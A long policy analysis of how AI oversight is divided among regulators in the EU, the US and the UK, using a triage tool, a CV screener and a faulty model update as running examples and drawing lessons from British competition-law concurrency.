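Suppose a software firm wants to sell German hospitals a triage tool built on an American developer's language model. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an independent assessment under medical-device law, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Under the Omnibus, such a product goes through the medical-device assessment procedure. The rules for listed uses begin eight months before those for medical devices, and the Omnibus does not expressly specify which starting date applies to a product that falls under both.

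The firm needs information from the developer to show that its tool is safe. The two must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A careful firm would ask for notice of every update so it could retest the tool.

A hospital is in a weaker position if it turns a general chatbot into a triage tool itself. It then takes on the duties of a manufacturer. The company behind the chatbot must tell the hospital about known limitations and failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system. The hospital could therefore have to meet its new duties without this information because of one sentence in the terms of use.

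The software firm then has to manage risks, check its data, keep records and ensure that people can oversee the tool. To test whether the tool is biased against patients from some ethnic groups, the firm may need sensitive data about them. The amended Act allows the firm to use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and requires it to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. This resolves part of the conflict between privacy and bias testing that British regulators face.

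Next, a *notified body* examines the tool. This is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. It checks the tool against the medical and AI requirements together. A notified body for medical devices can do this if it has already met certain standards of independence and competence, but it must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If few bodies are approved, firms would face long queues, even though each firm needs only one assessment.

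Before using the tool, a public hospital must assess its effects on patients' fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The Commission published a draft template for the rights assessment in November 2026, Uuk reports.

Once the tool is in use, the authority for medical devices normally supervises it. Under *Article 74* (2024), member states may choose another authority if they ensure coordination, and existing medical-device procedures replace those in the AI Act where they give equivalent protection. This is a sensible way to avoid two safety investigations. However, the notified body has assessed the tool but not every later version of the model inside it. If the developer releases a faulty update, the software firm must notice the change before the device authority can learn of it.

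### Spain, Germany and Ireland

Member states can create a new authority, expand an existing one or spread the work among many. The table draws mainly on a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

| Country | Main authority | Role of other regulators | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency, set up in 2023 | Sector authorities also supervise | Implementing law still a draft in June 2026 |
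| Germany | The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as energy and telecoms | Financial supervisors oversee AI in financial services | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Ireland | None: 15 existing bodies share the work | Each supervises its own field | Bodies designated in 2025, with a coordinating AI office planned for August 2026 |

Spain's agency can hire AI specialists and keep them on AI work, but it has to learn about each industry. Ireland's 15 bodies already know their industries, but each needs staff who understand AI and could lose them if it has too few AI cases. Britain's smaller regulators lost competition law specialists for that reason. These are predictions, since the main high-risk rules have not taken effect and no country has a record of enforcing them.

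Germany chose a middle course. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and it receives complaints. For AI directly connected with regulated financial activity, the law the Bundestag (2026) passed leaves supervision to BaFin, the federal financial regulator, or to whichever other authority already supervises the institution.

Germany's arrangement still depends on cooperation. eco (2026), an association of internet companies, welcomed the network regulator's central role but objected that its coordination centre cannot give instructions. In comments printed in a Bundestag paper, Germany's federal states asked for one authority to enforce the AI Act's outright bans, because they would otherwise have to build up extra expertise.

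German companies must also deal with data protection authorities. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, by a consultancy that sells data protection advice, argues that these authorities usually matter more to firms using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible for now because data protection law already applies and the high-risk rules do not.

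EU member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves notified bodies. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither. Germany's law has probably since raised the number of states with both to ten.

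Official figures looked worse, partly because they measured something different. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points. In April, three of those eight, including Spain, were still waiting for final adoption of their decisions.

People may have nowhere to complain even after a country designates its authorities. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law named three market surveillance authorities in 2025. But in August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported, in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, that new EU rules had begun to apply while Denmark still had no national supervisor or complaints route. Both could be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time.

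These delays also affect bodies that protect fundamental rights. All 27 states have named such bodies, but the Omnibus requires them to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. An equality body in a state without a market surveillance authority would have nowhere to send its request, although it could still use any powers it has under other laws.

Many authorities will share the work even after every member state has made its appointments. The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that a single AI regulator is not possible, because nobody can now regulate banking without regulating banks' use of AI. That is a good reason to involve bank supervisors, but 2,000 authorities could still read the Act differently. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) concludes in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* that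 differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were not ready and governments were late in appointing the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
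| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company starts selling a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer could use an older CV screener indefinitely, and it might be hard to say whether an update to the underlying language model counts as a significant design change.

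The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities.

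Two almost identical CV screeners could now have different supervisors. If OpenAI sold a screener built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and could examine the model and screener together. If an independent software firm built a screener on the same model, a national authority would supervise that firm. Employers would answer to the national authority in both cases, so oversight of OpenAI's screener would be separate from oversight of how employers use it.

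For these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case against the system's maker under the AI Act, so the Act provides no alternative when the office is too busy to investigate.

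Regulators can still duplicate each other's work on large platforms. Grok is part of the social network X, so the AI Office oversees it under the AI Act, while the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against X. The Omnibus requires the authorities to coordinate and to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. But they need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. If X refused, officials might have to request the same documents twice.

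The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had raised concerns about the original proposal's delay to the high-risk rules. They had also opposed its plan to end registration for systems with listed uses that their makers judged not to be high-risk. The final law kept both the delay and the registration requirement, but shortened the registration form.

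Later criticism has focused on enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports complaints within Europe about the pace and resources of enforcement. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it does not specify staff numbers and leaves the decision to the normal budget process.

### American agencies and existing law

In the United States, an agency's authority over AI usually depends on what the AI is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. Banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce anti-discrimination law in lending, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it in hiring. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in much of the economy, including false claims about an AI product.

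The table shows who could deal with the faulty update in each place it does harm. The European column assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Where the flaw appears | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | AI Office, if the flaw breaches the rules on models | No agency with a general power over models |
| Bank's lending assistant | Financial supervisor | Banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
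| Hospital's triage tool | Medical-device authority | FDA, if the tool counts as a medical device |
| Employer's CV screener | National market surveillance authority | EEOC and state civil rights agencies |

American agencies have the sector knowledge that the EU is trying to preserve, but the laws they enforce leave gaps in their authority. For example, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. A hospital tool might therefore avoid FDA review because of how it presents its recommendations, even if it uses the same model as a tool that needs review.

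A gap can also arise when the government chooses not to use a power it has. The CV screener scores everyone the same way but disadvantages non-native speakers, which American law calls *disparate impact*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it. The law on hiring still applies, and rejected applicants can sue if they discover the bias.

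### Federal pressure on developers since June 2026

The federal government has put much more pressure on developers over cybersecurity. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of the most advanced models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes its two main parts as a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software weaknesses and a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

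The order states that it creates no compulsory licence. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

Within days the government used a different power, export control law, to stop a release. The law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, gives foreigners access to it. Lawfare reports that the department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. A public service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why a rule about foreigners took the models off the market for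 everyone. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this limit to show that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

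Commentators with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in practice made approval before release compulsory. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

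These measures show that a government can stop a frontier model quickly without an AI law. Commerce acted seven weeks before the AI Office's powers over models began. But without published criteria, developers cannot prepare to meet them, and the public cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic owed more to the company's dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude than to safety. Published criteria would make that claim easier to test. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way.

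Export controls are also poorly suited to most of the harms that sector agencies handle. They concern national security and foreign policy, so they could stop a model that helps attackers break into computer networks, but they would not normally help a borrower or job applicant whom a model treats unfairly. The withdrawal of Fable 5 also affected lawful users in every industry at once. The executive order did not give the FDA or the EEOC any new power over a model's developer.

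State governments fill some of the gaps in federal oversight. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. This ban could cover the CV screener even if the EEOC does not act. An employer in a state without such a law may face less scrutiny for using the same product.

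State laws can also add to duplication. After a serious incident, a developer might have to report to California, answer questions from the AI Office in Brussels and brief federal officials. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws. Ending them without a federal replacement would remove some duplicate duties but create new gaps in oversight.

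## How far does the competition record apply to AI?

Britain's experience of shared competition powers is a guide to AI oversight only where the same causes are present. Some clearly are, since Britain has left AI to busy regulators with few specialists, much as it did with competition law. But the regulators overseeing AI do not all enforce the same prohibitions, as the competition regulators do, and no authority can act on AI in every industry, as the CMA can on competition.

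### What the two have in common

Parliament gave the CMA a single duty, to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, while sector regulators have many duties. The CMA points out that the rail regulator, for example, is also responsible for health and safety. With AI, even the economy-wide authorities have to divide their attention, because the ICO covers every use of personal data and the EHRC covers every kind of discrimination.

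Competing duties may still do less damage to AI oversight than they did to competition enforcement. For Ofgem, a competition case was often extra work beyond running the energy rules. A finance regulator that examines a bank's lending assistant is checking whether the bank treats borrowers fairly, which is already part of its main job. That should make AI harder to neglect, although MPs thought the financial regulators had been slow to act on it.

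The shortage of specialists applies more directly to AI. Regulators that rarely ran competition cases lost the people who could run them. A small regulator could lose its AI staff in the same way, and AI companies can probably outbid any public body for them. But firms in every industry now use AI, so a regulator can give its staff practice by examining that use whenever it chooses, without waiting years for a suitable case.

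Sector regulators can choose between general law and their own rules in competition cases, but they may not have that choice with AI. Ofgem can deal with a gas network under the network's licence or the Competition Act, whereas a finance regulator cannot enforce data protection law. If it corrects a biased lending assistant under its own rules, the ICO may never hear about the bias. Competition guidance expects a sector regulator to tell the CMA about a suspected breach, but the DRCF cannot require the same of its members.

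Both fields also involve rich firms that can afford a long dispute, and some of the firms are the same. Amazon and Meta, which develop AI models, settled CMA competition cases with commitments in 2023. AI regulators may find it harder than competition regulators do to gather evidence against such firms. According to the CMA, its leniency programme and cartels hotline are an important source of cases for the sector regulators, but a developer that conceals a flaw in its own model has no co-conspirator with a reason to report it.

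### Separate laws and no authority of last resort

Because AI regulators enforce separate laws, they are less likely to neglect a case in the expectation that someone else will take it. The medical-device regulator knows that the ICO cannot judge whether a triage tool is safe, so it has little reason to leave that question to the ICO. Bias is an exception, because several regulators can each deal with part of it. But when a regulator does neglect a case, the loss is greater than in competition law. The CMA can pursue an abuse of dominance that Ofgem ignores, but nobody can apply medical-device law in the device regulator's place.

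Regulators are more likely to coordinate poorly when they enforce separate laws. A tribunal's ruling on dominance in telecoms helps the energy regulator with its next case, but the device regulator can learn little about safety from an ICO decision on patients' data. Sharing evidence is also harder. The CMA considers disclosure law flexible enough for closer work with sector regulators on market studies, whereas AI regulators have to check whether the law allows them to pass on a particular document for a different regulator's purposes.

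Stern's article for Oxera shows that regulators can work well together without holding the same power, an arrangement he calls *informal concurrency*. The first gas regulator, Ofgas, could not refer competition cases itself, so it gave the Office of Fair Trading information and advice about the industry. Within ten years their cooperation produced two major inquiries, which increased competition in gas and led to the separation of British Gas's businesses. The break-up of the airport owner BAA also followed an inquiry that grew out of informal cooperation with the aviation regulator.

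An AI sector regulator could pass on what it knows, as Ofgas did, but Ofgas had an economy-wide authority to pass it to. No UK body has residual jurisdiction over AI, so neglected flaws and unresolved disputes are both more likely. If a flaw in a model falls outside every regulator's remit, nobody can be blamed for neglecting it, and if two regulators disagree about a case, neither can settle the matter. In competition law, the CMA has settled its differences with sector regulators through discussion, probably helped by its power to take over their cases, which it has not used.

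### Checks before release and suppliers to every industry

A competition case can be worth bringing years after the conduct began, because it can still end the practice and deter other firms. Some AI risks require earlier action. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy.

The CMA's experience supports acting earlier in markets where a few technology firms hold lasting power. When the reforms took effect in 2014, people expected general prohibitions to adapt better than detailed rules and to make firms think about the actual effects of their conduct. The CMA still sees those advantages, but it also cites a 2019 review by the Digital Competition Expert Panel, which found that advance rules were faster and gave more certainty in digital markets. The CMA reached a similar view in its study of online platforms, partly because such rules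 can deal with a problem before it does harm.

If regulators had a duty to check AI models before release, they would be less likely to underuse their powers. Few people notice when a regulator doesn't open a competition case, but a company waiting for approval will complain. Regulators would be more likely to fail by causing delays or approving models carelessly. Coordination would also be harder, because each regulator whose approval was needed could hold up the same release. Competition law avoids that problem by letting only one authority investigate a case, but this would not work if each regulator had to check for a different risk.

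The competition record is therefore a better guide to UK regulators' existing powers, most of which apply only after release, than to any power to approve models in advance.

Sector regulators are more likely to underuse their powers over AI developers, because a single developer can supply many sectors. When Ofgem acts against a gas network, most of the benefit goes to energy customers. A finance regulator that investigated a language model would pay the full cost, while hospitals and employers that use the same model would share the benefit. Each regulator would also see only the complaints from its own industry, and several might ask the developer the same questions without knowing that others had.

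Competition law has a way to deal with a supplier to every industry. Ofcom could refer cloud computing to the CMA even though cloud providers serve banks and hospitals as well as telecoms companies. About three years passed between the start of Ofcom's study and the CMA's findings, which would be slow for AI, where developers release new models every few months. But the CMA had the power and the duty to examine the problem, and a UK regulator that traced a fault to a language model would have no equivalent body to refer it to.

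### Consumer law: another power that regulators seldom use

Consumer law suggests that regulators were no readier to use other shared powers, so their reluctance to use competition powers may not come from anything peculiar to competition law. Consumer law protects customers in every industry from misleading sales practices and unfair contract terms. The CMA shares the power to enforce it with all the sector regulators in the competition arrangements except the payments regulator. Local councils' Trading Standards services also enforce it and handle most cases. The detailed procedure for sharing competition cases does not apply to consumer law.

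Most sector regulators made little formal use of these powers in the years before the CMA reviewed them in 2024. The FCA was an exception, working closely with the CMA against unfair terms in consumer contracts. It has also recently used its competition powers more than the other regulators have, so money and staff for enforcement may matter more than which law a regulator is enforcing.

Regulators had practical reasons to avoid consumer law. Under most licensing regimes, a regulator can decide for itself that a firm has broken a rule and fine it. To enforce consumer law, it had to take the firm to court, which was slow and expensive. The court could order the firm to stop but could not fine it for the breach.

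This explanation is incomplete, because regulators can impose fines themselves under the Competition Act and most still rarely did so. The CMA adds that consumer law is difficult to enforce without regular practice, a difficulty that also discouraged competition cases. Low use of either law doesn't prove that customers lost out, since regulators may have solved the same problems through licence rules.

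The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 strengthens the CMA's consumer powers more than those of the sector regulators. It lets the CMA decide whether a firm has broken certain consumer laws and fine it directly. Sector regulators still have to go to court, though the court can now impose a fine. This should make their powers more useful, but the CMA's quicker procedure also gives them a new reason to leave cases to it. The CMA had suggested giving the direct powers to every enforcer. It now says this is for the government to decide, and that the sharing of consumer powers needs a closer review.

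Consumer law can sometimes help a sector regulator act against an AI firm it does not license. The CMA thinks the general powers may be particularly attractive in such cases. For instance, if the developer of a personal AI agent misled a borrower about a commission, a regulator might be able to take the developer to court even if the regulator's licensing rules did not apply. The power would probably be less useful against a developer that supplied only the bank, because such a developer would not have dealt with the borrower. Some regulators also lack the power. The Gambling Commission and the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, had no consumer law powers at the time of the review.

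### Critical third parties: reaching suppliers from one industry

Financial regulation now reaches further than consumer law. Regulators oversee some of the technology companies that supply banks, even though those companies hold no financial licence. HM Treasury decides which suppliers to include, using the process set out in its *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

1. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA usually recommend a supplier, although the Treasury can act without a recommendation.
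2. If the Treasury sees merit in the idea, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. It also has to consult the regulators.
3. The Treasury generally decides within another three months. It can designate the supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the service could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires it to consider how much essential activities depend on the service, and how many firms use it and of what kinds.
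4. To designate the supplier, the Treasury makes regulations, which Parliament does not debate or approve. It tells the supplier which of its services count as material.

After designation, the three regulators can make rules for the supplier, demand information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. They coordinate this work under a memorandum of understanding. Their powers cover only the supplier's systemic services to finance (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). Banks are still responsible for managing their suppliers. Designation is not the same as authorisation (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

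| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee begins to monitor the risk from shared suppliers |
| 2021 | The committee warns that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight |
| 2023 | Parliament creates the regime |
| 1 January 2025 | The regulators' rules take effect |
| 13 July 2026 | The Treasury's first designations take effect: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
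| 17 November 2026 | The Treasury announces five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

The first designation came nine years after the first monitoring. Passing a law took some of that time, but the regulators then had rules in force for 18 months with nobody to apply them to. That is about three times as long as the Treasury expects one designation to take. Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Computer Weekly reported.

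Pressure from MPs may have helped. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), and it made them in July. Since a designation normally takes about six months, officials had probably begun work before the MPs reported. The second group followed only four months after the first, so most of the difficulty seems to have been in getting started.

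None of the nine companies is a specialist AI developer, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses. The regulators could examine those services if they became material to finance. Hillier has said that the government may one day need to consider designating specific AI firms. HSF Kramer notes that new reporting rules on incidents and suppliers, due in March 2027, will help the regulators identify candidates for designation. But even if the Treasury designated OpenAI or Anthropic, the regime would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that was biased but ran without interruption.

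The regime shows that regulators of one industry can reach its suppliers, if Parliament gives them the power and ministers then use it. It is less promising as a model for every industry. A hospital may benefit if its cloud provider becomes more resilient for the banks' sake, but health regulators gain no power over the provider. If each industry copied the regime, a large AI developer could face separate rules and questions from each industry's regulators.

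Suppliers already face something similar across borders. The EU designated 19 technology suppliers to its financial sector in November 2025, and British and European regulators have agreed to coordinate their oversight. Bloomberg's European director, quoted by Wraight, said that "a coherent global approach will be key".

### Which lessons transfer?

The table ranks the main lessons of the competition record by how well they apply to AI, starting with the strongest.

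| Rank | Lesson from competition law | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A regulator or minister may leave a new power unused | Strongly | Most sector regulators seldom used consumer law either, and the Treasury took 18 months to designate the first suppliers |
| 2 | Regulators lose specialists when they rarely bring cases | Strongly, for small regulators | AI skills are scarce and well paid, though widespread use of AI gives regulators more chances to practise |
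| 3 | Regulators prefer their own familiar rules | Strongly | They did the same with consumer law, and AI regulators often cannot enforce one another's laws |
| 4 | Choosing one authority before a case opens prevents duplication | Weakly | One AI regulator could organise an inquiry, but it could not apply the others' laws |
| 5 | An economy-wide authority can act when a sector regulator does not | Weakly | The ICO and CMA can do so under their own laws, but no UK body covers the remaining AI risks |
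| 6 | A sector regulator can usually act against the firm that causes the problem | Not without new powers | AI developers often supply an industry from outside its rules, and finance needed a special law to reach its suppliers |
| 7 | A rise in the number of breaches found is a sign of progress | Not at all | The count was a poor measure even for competition law, and a successful check before release leaves no breach to count |

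## How could AI duties be divided without gaps or duplication?

Four proposals for changing who oversees AI were under discussion in Britain in 2026. They range from a new regulator for the whole supply chain to a review of where financial regulation should stop. The government has adopted none of them, and in December it was still defending the way existing regulators divide the work.

### Four proposals

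In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single, independent AI regulator with statutory powers. The regulator would take complaints about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing.

The regulator would enforce a new law covering every stage of the supply chain. Developers, integrators and deployers would each have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and would have to do more if their role or the risk was greater. The law would ban some uses, require advance approval for others that carry a high risk, and apply lighter rules to low-risk systems. Rijo counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm.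 The developer is best able to prevent the harm from the faulty update that marks down non-native English.

A "single" AI body could still share oversight with existing regulators. The committee's summary does not propose taking AI work away from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the medical-device regulator, so a bank might answer to both the FCA and the new body.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put more weight on developers' duties. It suggested that Britain may need five approaches together:

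- targeted rules for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety.

The committee thought each approach had limitations on its own, and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. A developer that released the faulty update might breach a duty to prevent harm even if no detailed rule mentioned language.

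Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, would keep the existing regulators and add a coordinator. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in 2023, would create an AI Authority to make sure regulators take account of AI, to align their approaches and to look for gaps between their responsibilities. He argued for a cross-sector bill in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament. Another speaker in that debate preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. This would cost less, but nobody would be responsible for comparing what the regulators did.

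In July 2026, Sheldon Mills of the FCA made a narrower suggestion, a review of whether general-purpose models should come within financial regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). He said more than a quarter of UK consumers already trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections did not apply. The review could still leave the regulatory boundary where it is.

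### The government's answer

Ministers have become less definite about legislation. In July 2025 Twycross (2025), a minister in the previous government, wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". By September 2026 a spokesperson would say only that ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). That month the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the business committee in a letter that the government was considering the full range of interventions.

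The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the reply emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Shortly before the reply appeared, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from representatives of ten organisations, called for an oversight body with enough power and money to hold AI companies to account.

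On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that he wanted countries to agree common principles before Britain passed an AI law. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could settle disputes between departments, but independent regulators would still decide their own cases.

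Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the sector-based approach on BBC television on 6 December. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away". The United States and China develop most frontier AI, and Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to it by acting alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive".

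Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The two positions are compatible if developers accept the checks voluntarily or under an international agreement. But the AI Security Institute already tests models on a voluntary basis, and an agreement may be a year away.

Reynolds's warning applies most strongly to compulsory tests before release, because a developer could respond by launching in Britain late or not at all. It is hard to say how likely that is, because although the European Union now has powers over the same developers, its market is much larger than Britain's. The warning matters little for most of the choices that follow. For example, an American developer loses nothing if British regulators have to agree within ten days which of them will handle a complaint about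 a bank.

### Who oversees models, and who oversees uses?

Parliament could give legal powers over models to the AI Security Institute, create a new authority, or extend each sector regulator's powers to the developers that supply its industry.

The institute already has the expertise, but developers show it unreleased models voluntarily and might share less with a body that could fine them. Parliament could avoid this by keeping the institute as a laboratory and letting a separate authority order tests and act on the results. This would add a second organisation, and warnings could get lost between the two, so the law would have to require the institute to pass on serious findings.

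Extending financial regulation would suit the consumers Mills described, since a chatbot that recommends a pension is giving something close to regulated advice, but it would not help a hospital. If health and education regulators did the same, one developer could face three sets of questions about the same model.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan argued that the government regulates better when it can identify a specific harm, and that privacy law and other existing rules already apply to developers. He was answering a question about managing risk at the design stage. His approach works for harms that people already recognise, but it is weaker for the faulty update because nobody had identified the harm before release.

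The case for leaving uses of AI to sector regulators is stronger, because they know their industries. The human rights committee's plan for approval in advance could also duplicate their work. The maker of a triage tool must already show under medical-device law that the tool is safe, and a separate AI approval would need much the same evidence. The EU avoids this by combining the two assessments. Hiring has no sector regulator, so a central body could check CV-screening tools with less risk of duplication.

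### Who takes what is left over?

Responsibility for unassigned risks could go to a central authority, to an existing regulator named as the default, or to ministers, who would assign each risk as it appeared. Leaving it to ministers requires almost no resources at first, but they have been slow to use such powers over chatbots and technology suppliers to banks. Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority would have to persuade others to fill the gaps it found.

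A body with residual jurisdiction also needs a rule to enforce. The business committee's duty to prevent harm could be that rule for AI developers, applying in every industry as the two competition prohibitions enforced by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) do. If sector regulators could also enforce the duty, Britain would have concurrency for AI.

British workplace safety law works in a similar way. A 1974 Act places general duties on employers, and regulations divide enforcement among the Health and Safety Executive, local councils and the rail regulator. Employers can learn what those duties require from half a century of guidance and court decisions, but AI developers would start with none.

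That uncertainty is the main drawback of a general duty. Almost any capable model can do some harm, so a developer would need to know how much prevention was enough. The business committee listed the lack of agreed definitions of harm first among the gaps, and an authority would struggle to enforce the duty without such definitions.

Other regulators could also refer awkward complaints to a residual authority to avoid handling them. Parliament could discourage this by requiring a regulator to explain why a complaint falls outside its powers before referring it.

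### Choosing a lead authority, and by when

Unlike a lead authority in competition law, a lead authority for AI could not decide a whole case, because each regulator enforces its own law. It could still send the developer a single request for evidence, keep a common record and tell the people affected what was happening. Parliament would need to let the regulators share confidential documents for this purpose, or the common record would lack the most useful ones.

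The law could assign a lead regulator in advance for each type of use, with the FCA leading on banks. Firms would know which regulator to expect, but the rule fails when one model causes harm in three industries. Letting regulators agree on the lead themselves is more flexible but can be slow. Firms waited months for joint advice from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

The two methods can be combined. The regulator of the industry where a harm first appears would lead automatically and hand over to a central authority once the evidence pointed to the model as the cause. No complaint would go unclaimed while officials discussed it. The handover would take some time, and a regulator might keep a prominent case too long.

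Competition guidance allows two months to choose a lead, which would be too long for AI because a developer could release another version of its model in that time. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. AI law could set the same limit for reporting serious AI incidents and allow ten working days to choose a lead.

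Tight deadlines will lead to some wrong choices, so regulators must be able to transfer a case later. A 24-hour limit would also do little about bias, because a bank may need months of decisions to detect it.

### When should a backstop apply?

The CMA's unused power to take over a competition case applies only after a regulator has opened one. A backstop for AI should also cover cases that no regulator has opened.

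Parliament could let the central authority decide when to use this power, as in competition law, or require it to examine a matter after certain events. These could include a regulator missing the deadline for choosing a lead, failing to respond to a serious incident, or receiving a report of a fault that another industry has already reported. An automatic trigger spares one public body from having to accuse another of failure. However, the authority would have to examine some trivial cases, and a regulator could deliberately miss deadlines to get rid of difficult ones.

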